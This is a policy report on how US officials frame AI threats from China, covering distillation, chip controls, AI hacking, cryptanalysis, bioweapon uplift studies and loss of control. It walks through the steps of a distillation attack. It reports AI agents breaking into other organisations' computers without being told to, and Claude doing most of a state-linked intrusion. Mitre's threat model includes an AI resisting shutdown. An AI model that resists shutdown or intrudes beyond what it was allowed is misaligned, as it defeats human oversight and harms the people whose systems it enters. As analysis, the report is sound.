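Some evidence counts against the flat claim that China has little regard for human control. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese military writers have also published concerns about whether AI is reliable enough for combat. However, an agreement without inspections and articles in professional journals are both weak evidence of what a military would do in a war. The comparison with the United States has also changed, because Trump rescinded the Biden-era ban on removing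 people from nuclear decisions.

Even if the claim is partly true, it can be a poor guide to policy. If a rival removes human checks and its systems then fail or hit the wrong targets, copying it would bring the same failures. The case for matching a less restrained rival depends on whether human checks do more harm by slowing systems down than good by preventing mistakes, and officials have not published evidence on that.

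### Theft and distillation

One way to steal an American model is to copy its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that hold everything the model has learned. The thief must break into the company's systems or recruit an insider to get them, but can then run the model at once, given enough chips.

Distillation needs no break-in. The attacker uses the model as a customer would and trains another model on its answers. Companies do this with their own models all the time, to make small, cheap versions of large ones. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it against the owner's terms of service, usually in these steps:

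1. The attacker opens many accounts, often through resellers or false identities, because the owner bars customers in China or watches for heavy use.
2. Software sends the target model a very large number of prompts, which the attacker has chosen to draw out a particular skill, such as writing code or working through a problem in stages.
3. The attacker saves the answers and discards the bad ones. With code this is simple, since a program can run each answer and keep those that work.
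4. The attacker trains its own model, the "student", on the pairs of prompts and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives the highest possible probability to the answers of the "teacher". In symbols, it maximises the sum of log *p*(answer | prompt) over all the saved pairs.

In textbook distillation, the student model is also trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every other word it could have produced. Commercial services usually reveal only the finished text, so an attacker gets less from each answer and needs more of them. The attacker also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation can save a follower a good deal of time and money in catching up, but it is not enough on its own to overtake the leader.

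The most detailed public evidence comes from companies. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect by examining individual accounts. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the company competes with the developers it accused. They do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

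Officials have given less detail. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered work against "malicious distillation attacks" without describing one. The 2025 assessment lists theft among China's methods, alongside investment, recruitment, research partnerships and sanctions evasion, some of which are legal. It reports that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80% of US economic espionage cases as of 2021. That figure is old and covers every industry, so it supports a general claim about Chinese espionage but not an estimate of how many AI models or how much AI research China has taken.

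### The argument over the race

Some analysts think talk of a race is dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that developers who believe they are in a close contest will cut back on safety work, since any delay may let a rival win. The rival sees them hurry and does the same, so talk of a race can start one that neither side had planned and make it harder for them to cooperate on slowing down. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh added that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive for AGI (AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work). China's published plans put more weight on spreading AI through industry. For a related reason, Mark Beall, formerly of the JAIC, distinguishes the race for commercial and military advantage from the race towards superintelligence.

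Supporters of the race framing usually reply that China could be a threat without pursuing AGI. Better targeting, cheaper drones and faster factories would all matter in a war over Taiwan. Supporters also doubt that Beijing would match any American restraint. They can point to its reaction in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of frontier models. WVIA reports that a Chinese government spokesperson called the proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition.

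That reaction is weaker evidence than it seems. Beijing was responding to an American company whose products it cannot easily buy, and days later Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. Neither statement shows what China would accept in a negotiated deal with verification. The available evidence supports the critics' point that officials have not shown that China is sprinting to AGI, but it also supports the officials' view that China wants military AI and is not far behind. The two sides differ most over how much a lead of several months is worth and whether keeping it justifies skipping precautions.

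### Bans and security duties

Congress and the President have responded with several measures, which address rather different dangers.

The annual defence bill for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems. A separate provision covers the intelligence agencies. One risk is that staff will type sensitive information into a service whose operator must obey Chinese law. The model itself could also have a hidden flaw or bias, and that risk remains when an agency runs an open DeepSeek model on its own computers, even if no data leaves those computers. The ban does not slow DeepSeek's research or stop anyone from distilling American models.

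Section 1513 of the same law requires the Pentagon to draw up a framework of cyber and physical security standards for its AI suppliers and to write the standards into contracts. The framework must address dangers such as insider threats, tampering with data or components, and model theft. Because it applies through contracts, it doesn't cover developers that do no business with the Pentagon, even if their models are very capable.

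In Section 6601, which deals more directly with theft, Congress told the National Security Agency to write an AI security "playbook" through its AI Security Center. The agency must identify weak points at advanced AI developers and data centres, determine which information would help a foreign rival most, and suggest ways to detect and stop attempts to take it. Companies are not required to follow the playbook.

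The voluntary partnerships under NSPM-11 run through the same centre. The White House text also allows the partners to do security research that companies could not do alone, and offers them technical help similar to what defence contractors already receive. The partnerships are well suited to detecting distillation, because an attacker can spread its accounts over several companies, and an agency that hears from all of them may see a pattern that no single company would. Trump's order to the Director of National Intelligence to study foreign AI could also improve the thin public record described above, if the agencies publish some of what they learn.

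### Do chip sales fit the stated threat?

The United States has more control over advanced chips than over any other part of the AI supply chain, and the Commerce Department has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Officials' record of guarding this advantage in 2026 is mixed, although one would expect them to guard it closely if they believe that a Chinese lead would endanger the country.

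In January the department relaxed its export policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and on equivalent and weaker products. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States, and the sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Buyers must screen their own users, and the existing bans on military customers still apply.

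The volume cap protects American supply but only loosely limits Chinese computing power, since it would allow one chip for China for every two sold in the United States. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and fund American research. Beijing has shown little wish for that dependence. It resisted the H200 at first and then let a small number of companies buy limited quantities, according to The Korea Times, while Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the licensed chips were still not moving. So far, Chinese policy has limited the effect of the January decision more than American policy has.

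In November, by contrast, the department tightened its controls. The older controls applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described a new rule that subjects sales to such third-party centres to much closer scrutiny. The rule took effect on 19 November.

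The rule measures computing power by total processing performance, which scores a chip by how many calculations it can do and how precise they are. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, each scoring roughly 16,000 points. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among sites. It can also apply to chips already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign operator needs a licence if it later starts renting such chips to a Chinese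 company above the threshold.

The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement if their suppliers report the sales. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. How well the rules work will depend on enforcement. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

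Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that the November rule removes the export category for AI model weights, a category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The removal is in tension with the warnings about theft, although the practical loss is small because a licence requirement does not stop thieves. But the category could have given officials a say when a company wanted to place its most valuable weights in a foreign data centre.

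The two rules make more sense as an effort to control the terms of China's access to chips than to deny it. A Chinese company may apply to buy H200s openly, under conditions, but may not rent large numbers of them abroad without scrutiny. This policy is coherent if the main worry is evasion or military use, but it is harder to defend if the worry is that China will overtake the United States, because civilian developers use the same chips to train the models that would put China ahead.

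Diplomacy has also influenced export controls. In November 2025, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted firms. Without the rule, a blacklisted company can keep trading through an affiliate that is not on the list. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

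By September 2026 the administration's position sounded firmer. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken national security export controls "off the table" in its talks with China. The Korea Times found no mention of the controls in either government's early accounts of that month's summit in Washington. In 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials had tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls. Analysts quoted in the same article think Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips.

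The US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The South China Morning Post's *China and US hold dialogue AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the channel grew out of a promise of formal talks that the two leaders made in Beijing in May. The US can treat China as its main rival and still cooperate on this, because countries that fear each other's weapons have good reason to make sure that an accident does not look like an attack. But Trump gave little sign of wanting more. Before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

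Congress may force a choice between tighter controls and the Busan truce, which runs until January 2027. The Senate has added the MATCH Act to its version of the next annual defence bill. The act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, which still needs those machines to make advanced chips in volume. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the newspaper that Beijing would treat any new controls as a breach of the truce and retaliate by restricting rare earths.

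## What do officials say about AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons?

US officials' warnings about China mostly concern its overall strength. Officials also warn about what AI lets attackers do, whether they are foreign intelligence services, criminal gangs or individuals with a grudge. They talk most about hacking, for which there is now a good deal of public evidence. They mention biological and chemical weapons less often, and the evidence on those threats comes almost entirely from tests.

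### The steps of a cyberattack

A typical attack goes through four steps, though hackers often repeat or skip some of them.

1. The attacker chooses targets. This means finding organisations with something worth stealing or breaking, and learning what software they run and who works there.
2. The attacker finds a flaw. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider do things the maker never intended. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is especially valuable, because no fix exists.
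3. The attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw reliably. Many attackers skip the flaw and trick an employee into giving up a password, which is known as phishing.
4. Once inside, the intruder collects more passwords, moves from machine to machine, and steals, alters or locks data.

Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take scarce experts days or months. An AI model that can do this work removes the shortage, since anyone with enough computing power can run many copies at once. Speed matters most in the last step, when the intruder has to act before the defenders' staff respond. An automated intruder can try thousands of actions before a person reads the first alert.

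### What officials claim AI has changed

On 25 March 2025 a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on AI and hacking. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, testified in private, as did the CDAO and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The public record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), therefore contains the views of outsiders, namely Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation, and executives from Scale AI and Cohere, two companies that sell AI to governments.

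Only one of them, David Ferris of Cohere, described AI hacking as already under way. He said that, according to reports, hostile countries were using AI to automate intrusion attempts, write more convincing phishing messages and make deepfakes, but he named no incident. Mitre spoke about AGI, which did not yet exist. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit flaws so well that a country could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", one that leaves the victim unable to hit back. It might also act as a "malicious mentor" that walks amateurs through making destructive malware.

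The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted the Pentagon to have the same abilities. He focused the hearing on how to field both offensive and defensive AI tools. The skills used to find flaws in an enemy's network can also find them in US networks, and officials who warn about AI hacking usually want the United States to have more of that capability.

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. Six months later Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people intervened for only a few decisions in each operation. The intruders got into only a small number of the targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

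Officials' warnings then became more urgent. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard told senators that AI would make hackers faster. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an unusual joint warning about attacks using frontier models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the partners wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told company boards to check that their defences would work in a real incident, and to use AI for defence as well as for efficiency.

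In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others made the same forecast in an open letter. They wrote that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water plants were at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI, security services or both, so they gain if customers are frightened. But OpenAI also acted to its own disadvantage when it placed its Astra model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

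The claims are best supported for finding flaws and writing exploits, where companies have measured what their models can do. The evidence that AI can run most of an intrusion comes from a few cases that companies have described from their own records, including break-ins in 2026 by AI agents that nobody had told to attack. Officials have published little evidence of their own on any step, and Cyber Command probably gave its most detailed testimony in the closed sessions.

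### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had in any earlier full year.

These figures measure the discovery of flaws, much of it by people who want them fixed. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Attackers will also start exploiting some of the flaws recorded this year later.

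Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. When VulnCheck reviewed it, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and each must confirm that a report is genuine, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. AI can help write the fix, but a hospital that can't switch off a machine to update it will still be exposed. Attackers can also work out the flaw from the published fix and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

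Hurried software repairs can also cause problems. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Officials drew only one, indirect connection to AI, when Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

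### The cryptography findings

The most serious official warning of 2026 about AI and hacking concerned the mathematics behind encryption. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, would take far too long to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful quantum computer could solve the problems used in most of today's public-key systems, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

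AI's part in this became public on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum standard for digital signatures. The attack roughly halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. A scheme designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴.

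Claude took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs to find an attack on HAWK, which outside experts had been examining for two years, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into service. Claude also sped up a known attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a cipher that protects much of the world's stored data. The full cipher uses ten rounds, so this attack doesn't threaten it.

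Other people could check both results, but the HAWK attack was much easier to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explained that anyone can run it on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. Checking a speed-up like the one on AES requires a computer-checked proof and an expert to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Green also welcomed the timing, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, because the world is still choosing and installing new cryptography and it is better to find a bad design before everyone depends on it.

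The findings that alarmed the government came later and remain secret. On 2 December the NSA told everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, operators should find out where they use vulnerable algorithms, require the new ones in contracts, and plan to replace hardware that can't switch to them. The agency emphasized the components that check whether a device's built-in software is genuine, because owners often cannot update them after purchase.

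In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. They still asked industry to upgrade quickly. One reason to hurry is that spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they can break it. The NSA said adversaries were already doing this, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*.

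Early coverage tied the warning to the wrong discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published work on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie two of NIST's new standards. The work described a theoretical quantum attack that is slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as a response to this work. That would have been an odd response, since the advice was to adopt those same standards sooner.

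Anthropic and OpenAI clarified this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, which was referring to these findings on 2 December. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected systems, but their remedy, a faster switch to the new standards, suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The government's deadline is 2030, which President Trump had already brought forward from 2035.

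Outsiders can't test the claim as they could with HAWK, because the companies are withholding their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Google had made similar but more limited progress. By this account, no company has broken the encryption, but the companies think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

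### The request to pause

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency wanted further work limited to small teams that coordinate closely with it. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results, and that it is unclear whether every company complied.

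The companies neither announced a pause nor denied that the NSA had asked for one. The news agency AFP, in a report published as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took their statement as a sign that testing continues. AFP relied on a sentence saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, a view the companies attribute to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies also write in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but a small team working with the NSA could do that too. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

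Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in publishing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would make it harder to know which systems are safe. She also doubts that any country or small group of companies can keep a mathematical discovery to itself. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

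Her argument is strongest on early warning. Without the companies' findings, the NSA would have had less reason to hurry anyone, and an adversary might have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. Her argument is weaker on timing. If rivals are a year behind, a pause could delay their attack by some months, which matters while most systems still use the old methods. The delay matters even more for traffic that spies have already recorded, because no later upgrade can protect it. Rivals also can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. The case for a pause therefore depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how well they guard their work, and the public has little reliable information about either.

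At the hearing in March 2025, Mitre had told senators that AI companies and the government had no structured, secure setting in which to discuss what was coming. Officials were still able to issue a warning within months because the companies chose to report these findings to the government.

### Who names biological and chemical weapons as a threat?

Mitre brought up biological weapons only briefly at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. He said the government needed tests of whether a new model could help non-experts design a lethal and highly transmissible weapon.

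The fear that AI could help people make biological weapons appears more often in presidential documents. In NSM-25, President Biden told the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for their ability to help make biological and chemical weapons. President Trump rescinded that memorandum, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make dangerous pathogens. The plan called for research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate models for such risks. That September, Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

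In a 2024 report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the Department of Homeland Security concluded that AI could lower the barriers for people with less training. These documents are forecasts of what someone might be able to do with AI models, and none describes an attack that AI made possible.

### What the tests have found

Most evaluations measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. Testers use harmless stand-ins or paper exercises.

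In an early study that RAND published in January 2024, small teams posed as attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Judges rated plans from teams with a chatbot no more workable than plans from teams without one. Models then improved quickly. In April 2025, the research group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problem-solving in virology. Expert virologists, each given questions in their own field, answered about 22% correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

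A month later Anthropic reported on a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic technical training, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported at the end of 2025 that novices with a language model were much more likely to write workable laboratory protocols than novices with only the internet.

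All of these studies tested answers or plans. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in mid-2025 and published in February 2026. It gave 153 novices tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain that difference.

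So few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that using a chatbot most likely multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from a slight decrease to more than double. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but its results are only weak evidence of what current models would do.

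### The practical barriers

Sceptics argue that a lack of written knowledge was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that even large state programmes struggled, because people learn much of the skill through practice, working together for years, and secrecy kept those people apart. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective weapon from anthrax or botulinum toxin. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

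The same gap exists for new chemical agents. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a drug-discovery model could propose about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, but they did not make any of the molecules. Someone with such a list would still have to obtain the ingredients, produce the substance without being poisoned and find a way to spread it.

People who take the threat more seriously answer that models now help with the part of the work that used to require a mentor. A novice can describe or photograph a failed experiment and get advice on what went wrong. Models beat the experts on the virology test, which measured this kind of help. The laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 such advice was not enough for most beginners. The trial is weaker evidence about people with some training, who need less help and would be more dangerous with it.

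## Do officials treat loss of control as a threat?

Serving US officials seldom describe loss of control as a threat to national security. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Detailed warnings about it come mostly from former officials, outside researchers and a few members of Congress. President Trump has called the fear a hoax. But Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to.

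In May, Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, gave a House subcommittee a fairly typical account of the Pentagon's concerns. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) discussed China's spending on energy and computing, and Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf. He reported that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, but he mentioned neither AGI nor loss of control. The hearing was about technology programmes, so the omission is little evidence of Stanley's private views, but it does indicate what the department wanted Congress to worry about.

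Officials who write about control usually treat it as a quality to look for in a product. NSPM-11, for example, requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable. In his January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, so Hegseth had considered a form of the loss-of-control problem and decided to accept the risk.

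The government calls all AI "super intelligence", which can mislead readers about which systems officials mean. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". These phrases don't show that the two governments discussed systems beyond human ability. Some experts call "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

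### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, who used to work at the JAIC and is now an advocate, has proposed an unusually broad programme for dealing with the danger. In a 2025 speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he argued that the United States is in two races at once. The first is with China for economic and military power. He described the second, to build AGI or superintelligence, as "humanity against time, against our own creations".

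Beall separates the contest with China from the race to superintelligence because winning would mean different things in each. A country can use better drones once it builds them, but it benefits from building superintelligence first only if it can control the system, and Beall says nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Speed that helps against China could therefore be disastrous in the race to superintelligence. He warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe" and that the United States had perhaps three years to prepare.

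Beall called his programme "protect, promote, and prepare". Under "protect", he wants tighter export controls, identity checks on cloud computing customers, an end to research partnerships with Chinese universities tied to the army, and a threshold above which developers may not publish a model's weights. He also fears a war on the way to AGI, because a government that expected to fall behind for good might bomb data centres, kill leading researchers or sabotage a rival's training runs. He wants the United States and Britain to be ready to deter such attacks. He also wants spending on alignment research to match that of the Manhattan Project, and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override.

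*Promote* covers faster military adoption, less regulation, new power plants and data centres, and the sale of American AI to allies. Beall said the United States might need 20 more agreements like the one the administration had reached with the United Arab Emirates, provided they had the right security rules.

Under *Prepare*, Beall first wants classified tests of models for weapons risks and loss of control, and early warning of foreign AGI programmes. He then raises two options he calls "unthinkable". One is a "grand bargain" with Beijing, including an AGI treaty, under which the two countries would keep competing commercially and militarily but step back from a race neither could safely win. The other is for the government to take over AGI development if that development threatened the constitutional order.

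The evidence for Beall's claims is uneven. Developers say they cannot yet steer advanced systems reliably, and the events of 2026 support this. His claim that no army or firewall could stop an escaped superintelligence is a forecast about a system that nobody has built. He supports it with the opinions of scientists and company leaders, and notes that some of them are buying bunkers, which shows only that they are worried.

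Parts of the programme also work against each other. Both races use the same chips, data centres and researchers, so most of what Beall would promote to beat China would also bring AGI closer. He warns that AGI is hard to contain because dozens of facilities around the world already have the computing power it needs, yet 20 more foreign deals would create more of them. This spread also weakens his treaty. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and traces of radiation, but Beall notes that AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, and he does not explain how either side would catch the other cheating. His supporters could answer that the Cold War superpowers built weapons and negotiated limits at the same time, but those limits mostly covered missiles and launchers, which are easier to count than training runs.

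### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of RAND makes a more cautious case. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that experts disagree about when AGI will come and what will follow. He thought it plausible enough, and the consequences large enough, that the government should plan for it. His testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd, and it described five problems:

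1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive advantage, as in Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike". The prospect alone could speed up the race.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI could change what wins wars without producing any single decisive weapon. It might make forces easier to find than to hide, or make many cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. Mitre cites a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, in support of the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.
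3. Empowered non-experts. AGI could be the "malicious mentor" that Mitre described to the senators. He grants that knowing how to build a dangerous weapon is different from building it, but AI agents might do some of the work too.
4. Artificial entities. A system with enough autonomy could act as an independent player in world affairs, in ways its makers never intended. In the extreme case it would resist shutdown, because a system that someone has switched off can't achieve its objective. This is the loss-of-control scenario.
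5. Instability. Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they may be wrong. A country that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent lead might attack first.

Each obvious response to one of these problems can make another worse. Mitre doesn't state most of these conflicts, but they follow from his descriptions.

| Response | Problem it addresses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
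| Build AGI before China does | Wonder weapons | Rivals hurry too, which adds to instability, and developers have less time to make the system controllable |
| Spread AI quickly through the military | Systemic shifts | More systems act with little supervision, and thieves have more places to steal them from |
| Restrict the best models to a few trusted users | Empowered non-experts | Slow adoption leaves the military badly placed for a systemic shift |
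| Slow development until researchers can control the result | Artificial entities | A rival that keeps going may get a wonder weapon first |
| Tell rivals more about American AI | Instability | Rivals may learn enough to catch up |

Some measures largely avoid these conflicts. Better protection of model weights makes them harder for both criminals and rival states to steal. Planning for an AI system's escape takes few resources, so little is wasted if none ever escapes. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre listed three jobs for the government: understanding the technology, experimenting with military uses, and preparing for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Officials can do all three without agreeing on how likely AGI is.

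That modesty also makes the framework less useful. Mitre gives no probabilities and does not rank the problems, so the framework does not help an official who can work on only two of them choose which two. The first two problems also rest on different ideas of how technology changes the balance of power. If adoption matters more than invention, reaching AGI a few months before China is less valuable than the wonder weapon scenario implies, and there is less reason to risk losing control of AGI to get there first.

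### Atkinson's dissent

Beall raised his concerns with Congress again at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not address the main national security questions. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

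Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. He added that the federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know much more about how the models work.

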